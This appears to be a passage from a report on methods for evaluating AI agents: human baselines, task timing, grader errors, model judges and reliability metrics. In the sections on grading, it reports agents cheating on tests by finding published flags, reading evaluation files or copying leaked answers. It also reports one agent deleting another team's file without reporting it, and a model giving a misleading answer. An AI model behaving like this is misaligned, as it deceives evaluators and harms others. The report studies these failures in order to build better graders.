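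A weakness of this scheme is that the recorded times depend on how strict the expert is. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the expert could not check every detail. Every submission eventually passed the expert's review, but on 29% of tasks even the better submission scored zero from the automatic grader. Some of the recorded times may therefore be shorter than people would have needed to satisfy the grader.

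Flat hourly pay gives people no financial reason to give up early, but no reason to hurry either. As a compromise, the evaluator could pay for all time up to the limit and add a modest bonus for success. Any payment scheme will affect how people work, so the evaluator should choose one that resembles how the people to whom the claim compares the agent are paid.

### The average, the best or every attempt

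When several people attempt a task, the evaluator has to decide which result represents them. Srivastava and colleagues report both human attempts at each of the seven tasks in AppSci-Bench, which shows how much this choice can matter. The agent with Opus 4.8 averaged 54% across the tasks, based on three successful builds of each. The table compares this average with three references calculated from the same 14 human attempts.

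| Human reference | Average over seven tasks | Tasks on which the agent scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lower attempt on each task | 49% | 4 |
| Average of the two | 58% | 3 |
| Higher attempt on each task | 66% | 1 |

The agent is four points ahead of people, four behind or twelve behind, depending on the rule. With only two people per task, the data support little more than the conclusion that the agent and people perform about equally well.

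Taking the best attempt also makes the baseline depend on how many people took part. If each person independently has a 50% chance of completing a task, the best of two will succeed 75% of the time and the best of three 87.5%. Zhou and colleagues chose the best submission because quality varied widely between workers, but that seems a better reason to report the average and the spread. If the best human result is what matters, as when a firm would commission two versions and keep one, the agent should get the same number of attempts, and its best should be chosen in the same way.

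The estimate of how long a task takes people also depends on how their times are combined. Suppose three people take one, two and four hours. The arithmetic mean is 2.3 hours, and the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the times, is 2 hours. Zhou and colleagues averaged the two shortest valid times, which would give 1.5 hours. They brought in a third worker only when the first two workers' times differed by more than 30%, so their rule lowers the estimates for the tasks on which people varied most.

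### Four baselines from 2026

The four baselines in this table differ in nearly every choice discussed so far.

| Suite | People | AI tools | Time limit for people | Score reported | People | Best agent compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveAgentBench | Not described | Not stated | Not stated | One overall figure | 69.25% | 35.29% (Manus) |
| SlackBench | Three outside researchers | Allowed | Not stated | Average | 84.5% | 80.25% (Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity) |
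| AppSci-Bench | Two per task, no task authors | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Four hours, not strict | Each attempt | 49% and 66% (lower and higher attempts) | 54% (Opus 4.8) |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 20 junior workers, at least two per task | Barred | Not stated | Best submission | 27.79 out of 100 | 17.91 (GLM-5.2) |

LiveAgentBench supports the weakest claim. Its human score equals 259 correct answers to 374 tasks, so it probably counts one answer per task, but Li and colleagues don't say who gave the answers. While building the suite, they had two people answer each task independently and brought in a third when the two disagreed. If the human score comes from the same people, those people helped write the answer key for their own test. The result shows that some people could solve many of these tasks and that the best agent tested, a product from 2025, solved about half as many. Because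 we don't know who the people were, we can't use the result to compare agents with any particular group.

The SlackBench baseline measures researchers who had AI help. Its 95% interval, 77% to 92%, includes the best agent's score, so we can't tell from these data whether such researchers are better than that agent. Their lead over the other agents, which all scored below 74%, is fairly clear. But the baseline included only three people, so the interval is weak evidence about researchers in general.

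The overall SlackBench scores also average out large differences between categories. People led the best agent by 91% to 71% on searching for information, but trailed it by 75% to 83% on working out who fits a description from patterns in long conversations. Li and colleagues weight the four categories equally, although one has 58 questions and another has 14. If every question counted equally, people would score about 87% and the agent about 80%, which nearly doubles the gap.

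AppSci-Bench provides evidence of what people contribute when they work with a model, at least for these seven tasks. People working with a model had final scores close to the agent's, but they were better at finding out what the client wanted. They drew out 83% of the requirements that the simulated client would reveal only when asked, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5, the best model on this measure. They often sent the client more than 20 questions or replies and kept returning during the work, whereas the agent tended to ask its questions first and then build.

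OmegaUse-OfficeVal describes its human participants best of the four, and it is the only one that certainly measures human work done without AI. It supports the claim that the best of two or three junior workers produced better documents than any of the five models tested, but it doesn't show how a typical junior worker would compare with the models.

None of the four would be enough for a claim that an agent has matched people, which needs a test designed for that purpose.

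### How METR timed its tasks

Kwa and colleagues at METR used the most detailed timing procedure. They drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Of these, 558 were on the longer tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, and 286 succeeded. The other 249 were on 66 tasks that take a few seconds each, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, and 236 succeeded.

HCAST gave each contractor a target score and measured how long they took to reach it. RE-Bench gave people a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so the researchers gave each of those tasks a length of eight hours. METR's staff did the very short tasks in a purpose-built web application, because the usual setup can add tens of seconds to each timing. The application's clock started after the general instructions and stopped when the person chose an answer.

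To get the length of an HCAST task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times:

task length = exp[(ln t₁ + ln t₂ + … + ln tₙ) / n]

A few people take much longer than the rest to finish a task, and one very slow person can dominate an ordinary average. The geometric mean reduces that person's influence, and the researchers found that it also predicts agents' success better.

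The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks from similar tasks that people had completed. They also used runs by people who were checking that the task worked and hadn't followed the timing rules. The other 148 tasks in the study have human times.

The paper is not quite consistent about its success rate. The main text gives 286 successes in 558 attempts for HCAST and RE-Bench together, or 51%. An appendix gives the same 286 successes for HCAST alone, out of about 460 attempts, which would be 62%. The longer tasks took about four and a half hours per attempt, so at the 51% rate each usable completion time required nearly nine hours of human work, which is why such baselines are so expensive.

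In recordings of 50 attempts, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, people spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. A measured time of ten minutes may therefore include only a few minutes of the work the task is meant to test.

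### How far off a measured time can be

In March 2026, METR estimated how much completion times vary between people who succeed at the same task. The analysis treats each time as the true length of the task multiplied by a random factor, and assumes that the natural logarithm of this factor is normally distributed. The estimated standard deviation of that logarithm was 0.78.

For a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. For one person, that is 1.28 × 0.78 = 1.00 on the log scale. So 80% of single successful times will be within a factor of exp(1.00), or about 2.7, of the true length, which METR rounds to 3. If a task's true length is four hours, a single successful time will usually be between 1.5 and 11 hours.

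The geometric mean of several independent times is more precise, because its standard deviation on the log scale falls with the square root of the number of people:

80% error factor = exp(1.28 × 0.78 / √n)

| Basis of the task length | Standard deviation (log scale) | 80% of values within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One successful person | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Two | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Three | 0.45 | 1.8 |
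| Six | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| Twenty | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| One expert estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |

Using three people instead of one improves the estimate a lot, but the benefit of adding more people shrinks quickly after that. Getting an estimate within a factor of 1.5 takes about six successes, or about twelve attempts if half fail. In the original study, the longer tasks with human data averaged about 3.5 successes each, and the hardest ones probably had fewer.

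Expert estimates have a standard deviation of 1.05, only about a third larger than for a single timed person, and an estimate takes far less than nine hours of work. They seem a sensible way to sort tasks into rough lengths before deciding which ones to time.

Estimates deserve less trust than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, METR calculated the 1.05 from tasks that people had also completed, but it uses estimates for tasks without a successful time, some of which nobody managed to finish. Second, estimators may share a bias, which asking more of them will not fix. The developers who rated the SWE-bench Verified fixes were imagining an engineer who knew the code, so their estimates for easy fixes were far too low for newcomers.

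The calculation for timed people has a similar limit. It shows how close a group's result is to that of a very large group of the same kind, under the same conditions and counting only those who succeed. Timing twenty contractors would give a precise figure for contractors but tell us little about maintainers. These errors also carry over into any time horizon calculated from the task lengths.

### What to do with failed attempts

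Calculating task lengths from successful attempts alone makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to run out of time or give up.

The size of this bias depends on how many people fail. If half of all people could finish a task within eight hours, times varied as much as METR estimates, and everyone stopped at eight hours, the geometric mean of the successful times would be about 4.3 hours, compared with a true median of eight. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the bias. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest on their longer tasks, where the human success rate was often below 50%.

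They dropped failures for two reasons. First, working out how the chance of success grows with time on each task would take many more attempts than they could collect. Second, many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to agents. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The bonus scheme also encouraged people to give up. Counting all of these failures as evidence that a task is long would overstate its length.

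This second reason is a good one for dropping some human failures but a poor one for dropping others. The researchers acknowledge that if a task requires a lucky guess, people and agents will both fail it often, and dropping the human failures hides a real difficulty.

Survival analysis offers a way to use the failures. Medical researchers developed it for studies that end while some patients are still alive, when all they know is that those patients lived longer than the study. In the same way, someone who stops work after four hours without finishing shows that he or she would have needed more than four hours. The method looks for the distribution of times that makes all the observations most likely:

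likelihood = product of f(t) over people who finished × product of S(t) over people who stopped

Here f(t) is the probability density of finishing at time t, and S(t) is the probability of needing longer than t.

Suppose two people finish a task in one and two hours, and two others are still working when they reach a four-hour limit. The geometric mean of the successful times is 1.4 hours. Three of the four people took longer than that, so it understates the group's typical time. With METR's standard deviation of 0.78, the survival calculation gives a typical time of about 3.1 hours.

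This calculation assumes that when someone stops, we learn only that they would have needed longer. A fixed time limit satisfies that assumption, but a pay scheme that rewards people for abandoning hard tasks does not. If the contractors left because they could see they were far from finishing, the survival estimate would still be too short. If some of them could never have finished, they have no completion time to estimate. Wrong answers are also hard to handle. Someone who submits one after ten minutes believed the work was done, so we learn little more than that a correct answer would have taken them longer than ten minutes.

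An evaluator can make failures more useful by asking people why they stopped and by paying them to continue until the limit. The evaluator can then exclude people who were interrupted or badly matched to the task, and treat the remaining failures as unfinished attempts. I would be wary of using either the length from successes only or the survival estimate alone. Reporting both shows how much depends on the failures. METR's March 2026 analysis lists accounting for failed attempts among the reasonable changes that it had not yet tried.

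### What a baseline report must disclose

A human score can't be interpreted, or compared with a later one, unless the report says how the evaluator obtained it. At a minimum, it should include the following:

- How many people took part, how the evaluator recruited and screened them, what relevant experience they had, and whether any of them helped to build the suite.
- What they knew beforehand about the code, the organisation or the kind of task, and what instructions and practice they received.
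- Which tools they could use, including the name and version of any AI system, how the evaluator enforced the rules, and where the agents' tools differed.
- The time limit, when the clock started and stopped, and whether it included breaks, reading and revisions.
- The pay, including what earned a bonus and what people gained or lost by giving up.
- The number of attempts at each task, with failed, abandoned and excluded attempts counted separately and the reasons for them.
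- How the evaluator judged success, and whether the people's work went through the same grader as the agents' work.
- The rule for combining people's results, the spread between people, and the same rule applied to the agents.
- Which tasks have no human data, and who estimated their difficulty and from what evidence.
- The dates of the human attempts and the version of the suite.

Publishing the anonymised result and time of every attempt is better still, because readers can then calculate a best score instead of an average, or add back excluded failures, without recruiting new participants.

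## Grading the work when success is hard to check

Human and agent scores both depend on the grader, which can accept work that fails the task (a wrong acceptance) or reject work that does it properly (a wrong rejection). How often these errors happen depends largely on the task's verifiability, meaning how easily and accurately someone can check the result. For example, a multiplication is much easier to verify than advice on whether a company should enter a new market.

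### Why language work is hard to verify

Much of the work people give to language models has several good answers. One SlackBench task is to write a recommendation letter for a research assistant, and two excellent letters might have hardly a sentence in common. Even code can be written in different ways that work equally well. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), which compares software tests with manual review, an agent wrote a function for cutting up text that contains emoji. Its code was longer than the maintainer's and organised differently, but METR judged the two functionally identical.

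Requests also leave a lot unsaid. Someone who reports a bug in one part of a program usually wants it fixed wherever it occurs, but may not think to say so. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives other examples of unstated requirements in coding, such as following the project's conventions and writing tests that would catch a bug. Evaluators can avoid the problem by specifying everything. One Terminal-Bench task, for instance, states that the agent's code must be at least 5,000 times as fast as an existing library. Such detail makes grading easier, but evaluators then learn little about how an agent handles the vague requests people normally make.

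Some flaws are visible only to experts and do no harm until much later. In one task from the first version of FrontierCode, Cognition asked agents to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same for now, but if a maintainer later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line of each long warning will go to the new place. In other kinds of work, the harm can take even longer to appear. A badly drafted contract, for example, may cause no trouble until there is a dispute.

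### Exact answers

The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a known one. In many cybersecurity tasks, the agent has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The grader might reject a correct flag because the agent submitted it with an extra quotation mark. It will also wrongly accept a flag that the agent copied from a published solution.

An exact match shows that an agent's answer is right but not how the agent got it, and cheating can be common. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reviewed runs by 22 models on one set of capture-the-flag tasks. Under ordinary instructions, more than a third of the passing runs involved cheating. Some agents searched the web for solutions, and others read the flag from the evaluation's own files.

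### The final state of a database or computer

When a task changes something, the grader can inspect the result. *PAUSE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on a simulated health platform with appointments, activity records and a shop. In the shopping tasks, the assistant must find and buy the best product that meets the user's requirements. The grader checks the product, quantity, size, voucher and budget.

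A grader that checks only the purchase will wrongly accept a run in which the assistant buys the right product but also deletes the user's reminders. If two products meet the requirements equally well and the grader lists only one, it will wrongly reject an assistant that buys the other.

Side effects can matter more than the task itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A grader that measured only free space would have accepted this. Comparing the whole system with its expected state would catch the deletion, but could also reject good runs over harmless differences, such as an extra log entry. A sensible compromise is to list what must change and what must stay the same,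 and ignore the rest.

### Software tests

Software tests run the agent's code and compare its behaviour with what the test writer expected. One task in METR's comparison was to write a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The project's six tests check, for example, that the function visits 1, 2, 3 and 4, giving a total of 10.

The agent's function does this, but it also returns the list when it finishes, while the maintainers' function returns nothing. The instructions don't specify which is correct, and none of the tests checks the return value. If the project needs the function to return nothing, the tests wrongly accept the agent's code. If either behaviour is fine, a stricter test that required the function to return nothing would wrongly reject the agent's code.

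Tests from a project's history are often too strict, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Cognition's suite sometimes uses a language model to adapt the tests to the agent's function names and error messages. This should prevent many wrong rejections, but the model might adapt a test so far that it no longer catches a fault.

### Rubrics applied by a model

Using a rubric, or list of criteria, a language model can judge whether the work meets each one. SlackBench includes questions that rest on a false premise. One question is whether the team solved a problem with OpenRouter, a service for accessing language models, but the team's records contain no such problem. To pass, the agent has to decline to answer and give the right reason.

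Li and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol began its answer with "Yes—the workaround unblocked the runs". Only at the end did the model say that this referred to a different problem, and it never confirmed that the OpenRouter problem didn't exist. A lenient judge could wrongly accept that answer because of the late correction. An overly literal judge could make the opposite error and reject an answer that points out the false premise in different words from the reference answer.

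Criteria are easier to apply when they refer to something observable. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), agents turn design files into working web pages. The rubric scores whether the agent created the file of shared design settings before building the page's components, rather than whether it planned well. A judge can check the order in the transcript. However, an agent that builds an excellent page in a different order would lose points, so a rubric should include a criterion about method only when there is a good reason for it.

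### Blinded comparison by experts

If nobody can write down what makes the work good, experts can compare finished pieces. GDPval, the suite of professional tasks from many occupations, uses this method. An expert in the occupation sees a model's work beside a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

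An expert comparing sales forecasts may notice that one is much easier to act on, which a rubric might miss. But the expert may also prefer a polished spreadsheet without noticing a wrong formula in it, or mark down a correct one because its layout is unfamiliar. Hiding the source keeps experts from penalising work because a machine produced it, unless they recognise the model's style.

A comparison also gives only a relative result. A model whose work is preferred to professionals' work half the time has matched them, but their work may have been excellent or barely usable.

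### Passing the tests and being usable

Software provides the best evidence of how far a convenient grader can differ from a realistic one. Researchers can run a patch (a proposed change to a program's code) through the tests and then show it to people who know what the project would accept.

METR's 2025 comparison used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found that none could be merged into the project without changes, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

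These four patches still had some value. METR estimated that fixing them would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks. Four is also a very small sample. Even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, there would be about a 6% chance that none of these four were.

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of these. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness. After this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged, and the models'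 adjusted scores averaged 24 points below their test scores.

The tests rarely rejected valid work. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on just one issue. OpenAI's audit of the same suite found overly strict tests far more often, but it covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing.

METR helped the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a problem in every passing patch in the earlier study. But each agent had only one attempt, which hurt them, since human developers usually get to revise their patches after a review. Some of the rejected patches had bugs, while others were just untidy, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the untidy ones. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the one-half figure may not hold for current agents.

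METR also found that the gap between tests and maintainers grew by about 10 points a year, but this evidence is weak. When the analysis includes only models that were the best at their release, the estimate falls to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

FrontierCode tries to build the maintainers' standards into the grader. Maintainers mark a criterion as blocking if they would refuse to merge a patch that failed it. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other patch is scored by the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. The grader checks whether the patch works and stays within scope. It also checks that the agent's own tests fail on the original, broken code, since a test that passes there can't have detected the bug.

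FrontierCode 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug. Five of the eight models that Cognition compared at the launch in October 2026 show how the scores changed:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
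| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Stricter grading may explain part of this, but the new tasks are also larger. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, so the comparison can't separate the effect of grading from the effect of task size.

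A patch that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points on style, so the 45.5% score isn't the share of patches that maintainers would merge. The share that clears those criteria is at least 45.5% and probably higher. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private, so its grading is hard for outsiders to check.

### How often model judges agree with people

Evaluators who use a model as judge usually compare a sample of its verdicts with people's. The SlackBench and PAUSE studies report the following agreement:

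| Suite | Judge | Work judged | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlackBench | GPT-5.4 | One agent's answers | 264 judgments | 95.8% |
| PAUSE | Gemini 3 Pro | Easy / hard tasks | Not reported | 87.2% / 85.1% |
| PAUSE | Gemini 3 Flash | Easy / hard tasks | Not reported | 86.1% / 84.7% |
| PAUSE | GPT-5 | Easy / hard tasks | Not reported | 84.6% / 83.4% |
| PAUSE | GPT-5-mini | Easy / hard tasks | Not reported | 80.2% / 77.1% |

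On SlackBench, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 11 of 264 judgments. The sample is less varied than its size suggests. Only 126 of the suite's questions have a single verdict, so the other 138 judgments must be checklist items for its 14 summaries. All the answers came from GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and the judge may do worse on answers from agents that write differently.

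How a judge grades misleading answers like the one to the OpenRouter question could change GPT-6 Astra's overall score by about six points and Claude Opus 5.5's by about two. GPT-6 Astra gave such answers to 25% of the questions in that question's category, and Opus 5.5 did so for 8%. The category makes up a quarter of the overall score.

Li and colleagues also had three models judge the answers of six agents, and each pair of judges agreed at least 95% of the time, so the choice of judge made little difference. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the judges were right, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

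The PAUSE results are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't say how many runs people checked. With 50 runs, for example, an agreement rate of 85% would have a 95% interval of about 73% to 92%, which is wider than any difference between the judges. GPT-5-mini's agreement may have been lower because it tended to judge a run on its own merits instead of comparing it with the reference summary it was given.

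PAUSE's default judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested. It ranked first on the hard tasks it judged, completing 59%, while second-placed Gemini 3 Pro completed 48%. On the shopping tasks, where a program checked the final state, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.59 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.72. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the tasks need different skills and Gemini 3 Flash ranked only fourth on the easy tasks it judged. Still, an evaluator can remove the doubt by choosing a judge from outside the comparison or having a second model regrade a sample.

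### What an agreement rate can hide

A judge can agree with people on most runs and still do very poorly on the cases that matter. Suppose it grades 200 runs, of which 180 are obviously right or wrong and 20 are difficult. If it gets all the obvious ones right and guesses on the rest, it will agree with people about 95% of the time. But if two strong agents both succeed on the obvious cases, the difference between their scores will depend entirely on the judge's guesses.

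Agreement is also easy to achieve when nearly all runs have the same outcome. If an agent fails 95% of its tasks, a judge that rejects everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the judge that rejects everything, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 95%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. In LH-Bench, Gupta and Chandwani had three models judge the same 92 runs, first with a rubric written by a model and then with one written by experts. The average kappa between judges rose from 0.46 to 0.60. Expert rubrics evidently helped, but the judges still disagreed fairly often.

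An evaluator should report the judge's errors separately for good and bad work, and for easy and hard tasks. Human reviewers are most useful on runs where two judges disagree, or where one agent passed and its close rival failed. These runs will make the judge look worse than it is on average, so estimating its overall error rates still requires a random sample.

### Correcting a score for grader error

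If the evaluator knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to correct the success rate. The grader accepts some good work and some bad work:

observed rate = true rate × true acceptance rate + (1 − true rate) × false acceptance rate

The true acceptance rate is the share of good work that the grader accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of bad work that it accepts. Solving for the true rate gives:

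true rate = (observed rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The table shows its effect for a grader that accepts 95% of good work and 10% of bad work.

| Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 94.1% |
| 60% | 58.8% |
| 40% | 35.3% |
| 20% | 11.8% |
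| 10% | 0% |

Correcting for the grader's errors hardly changes an observed success rate of 60%, because the good work that the grader rejects nearly offsets the bad work that it accepts. An observed rate of 20% falls to 11.8%, because a weak agent produces a lot of bad work for the grader to accept by mistake. The correction therefore raises the ratio between the two agents' success rates from three to five.

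METR's adjustment for strict maintainers is a special case of this formula. Dividing by 68% is the same as assuming that maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a corrected rate of 50%. If they also accepted 5% of bad patches, the corrected rate would be (0.34 − 0.05) / (0.68 − 0.05), or 46%.

The formula uses the false acceptance rate, which is the share of all bad patches that the grader accepts. A common mistake is to use the share of accepted patches that are bad, such as METR's finding that about half of the accepted patches were unusable. Suppose a grader accepts 60 of 100 patches, 30 of those 60 are bad, and all 40 rejected patches are also bad. Half of the accepted patches are bad, but the false acceptance rate is 30/70, or 43%, because there are 70 bad patches in total.

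The correction is only as precise as the error rates it uses. If an evaluator checks 50 pieces of bad work and finds that the grader accepted 5 of them, the estimated rate of false acceptance is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 22%. Across that range, an observed success rate of 60% corrects to between 52% and 62%. An observed rate of 20% corrects to between zero and about 18%, a range too wide to be much use in judging the agent.

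The formula also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every agent. Suppose two agents each actually succeed half of the time, and the grader accepts 95% of the good work from both. If it accepts 5% of the first agent's bad work and 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more persuasively, the observed success rates will be 50% and 57.5%. Correcting both rates with the same average error rate would not remove the second agent's false advantage.

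Auditing each agent directly avoids this assumption. People check a random sample of the runs that the grader accepted and another of those it rejected. If the grader accepted 60% of the agent's runs, and people find that 90% of the sampled accepted runs and 10% of the sampled rejected runs were good, the estimated true success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. This method takes more human time when there are many agents, but it is safer when the agents' scores are close.

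### Checking a grader before using it

Several easy checks can find faults in a grader before anyone runs an agent. The most obvious is to submit a reference solution known to be good, which should pass. The grader may accept only that solution, however. For FrontierCode, each task's writer also had to submit a valid solution that differed from the reference. If the grader rejected it, the criteria were too rigid.

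The reference solution may be faulty. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference differs from the change the project originally merged, in part because reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the originals. In one case, an automated audit found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project.

An agent that does nothing should fail every task unless doing nothing is the right response, as it sometimes is in customer-service suites. If a customer requests a refund that the policy forbids, the database should not change, so an agent that never replies will pass a check of the final database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. The grader for such a task should also check that the agent told the customer about the refusal.

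Lazy and dishonest solutions test a grader harder than empty ones do. FrontierCode's task writers tried to get a passing score with work they knew was wrong or incomplete, and used Cognition's coding agent to look for more loopholes. They also wrote four solutions of different quality for each task to confirm that the grader could tell them apart. Cognition says the suite makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, though elsewhere on the same page it applies the figure only to wrongly accepted solutions.

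Language models can help find tasks whose instructions and expected results conflict. Koren and colleagues compared three models' ratings of customer-service tasks with one human annotator's ratings of 50 tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, where 1 would mean that a model and the annotator ranked the tasks identically. These correlations are high enough to use the models' ratings to decide which tasks people should review first, but too low to delete tasks without that review.

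### Runs that satisfy the grader without doing the task

Agents can still find ways around a grader that passes these checks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, measures how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rates ranged from under 1% of runs to more than 60%. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

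The rates are specific to Gray Swan's scenarios, so an evaluator can't use them to correct scores on another suite. But they show that wrong acceptances may be far more common for one agent than for another, and in that case applying the same correction to every agent fails.

Some opportunities to cheat are easy to remove. While developing SlackBench, Li and colleagues gave agents an access token that also opened the private repository containing the benchmark's answers, and a few agents copied them. Other opportunities are harder to remove because they are part of the task. METR's 2025 comparison used public projects and gave agents internet access, and several agents found the human solution online. In Kouremetis's study, explicit warnings reduced cheating considerably, but some models still cheated even when given the strictest warning.

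Evaluators therefore need to read transcripts, including those of runs that passed. For its time-horizon measurements, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review each flagged run and decide whether to change its score. A single review can miss cases. After METR found the copied solutions in its 2025 comparison, it checked every other run on the same tasks and found a few more.

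The evaluator also has to decide how to score runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs, 10 of them by cheating. Counting those 10 as failures gives a success rate of 40%. Excluding them gives 40 out of 90, or 44%, which assumes that without cheating the agent would have done as well on those runs as on the rest. Counting them as failures is better for a firm that wants to know how often it will get honest work. Excluding them makes more sense if the setup was at fault, for example because the evaluator left the answers where the agent could find them. The same method should apply to people who cheat in a human baseline, and the report should give the number of runs affected.

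## Turning task results into measures of performance and reliability

After grading, the evaluator has a table with a row for each task and a pass or fail for each attempt. Averaging the results shows how often the agent succeeds, but not whether it succeeds on the same tasks every time, how much its successes cost, or how much harm its failures cause.

### Success rate and partial credit

If an agent makes n attempts at a task and the grader accepts c of them, its success rate on that task is c/n. The suite's success rate is the average of these rates over all tasks, which many papers call pass@1. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) complains that papers often report only this number, too often from a single run, and rarely say how many runs they used. A single run can give a fair estimate of the average, but the agent might succeed on a different set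 of tasks in a second run.

Many tasks have several requirements, and the evaluator has to decide how to score an agent that meets only some of them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a suite of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. In the paper, an attempt passes only if it passes every check. Averaging the checks instead would give partial credit.

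Agents can rank differently depending on whether a task counts only when every check passes or earns partial credit. Suppose each task has five checks, and agent A passes all five on 60% of tasks and none on the rest, while agent B passes four of the five on every task. A scores 60% under either rule, but B scores 0% if every check must pass and 80% with partial credit. B is probably more useful if the missing item is a note that a clerk can add in a minute, but useless if the failed check is that the refund went to the right customer. Partial credit therefore makes sense when someone will notice what is missing and can finish the work with little effort, and the weight of each check should reflect how much work remains when it fails.

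### pass@k and pass^k

Two other measures describe what happens over repeated attempts at the same task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For p = 0.8 and k = 8, pass@8 is almost 100% and pass^8 is 16.8%.

pass@k suits work where a checker can pick out the good attempt. For example, a programmer with thorough tests can have an agent write ten patches and keep one that passes. pass^k suits work where every attempt counts. If eight customers make the same request, all eight should get the right result.

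pass@k also assumes that failed attempts do no harm, which is false if one of them refunds the wrong person. And it assumes that the checker is accurate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, and the checker accepts 95% of good work and 10% of bad work. The first attempt that the checker accepts will be good only 70% of the time (0.19 / 0.27), even though pass@k approaches 100% as k grows.

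Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate both measures from c successes in n attempts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard unbiased estimators, meaning that their average over many repeated evaluations equals the true value:

estimated pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

estimated pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

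Here "a choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from a set of a items, which is zero if a is smaller than k. The estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded.

### Why k should be well below n

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The estimated pass@8 is 100%, because any group of eight runs must include a success. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains only successes, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 16.8% instead.

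The table shows both estimates for other results, and how likely each result is if the agent's true success rate is 80%.

| Successes in 10 runs | Unbiased pass^8 | (c/n)⁸ | Probability of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 10.7% |
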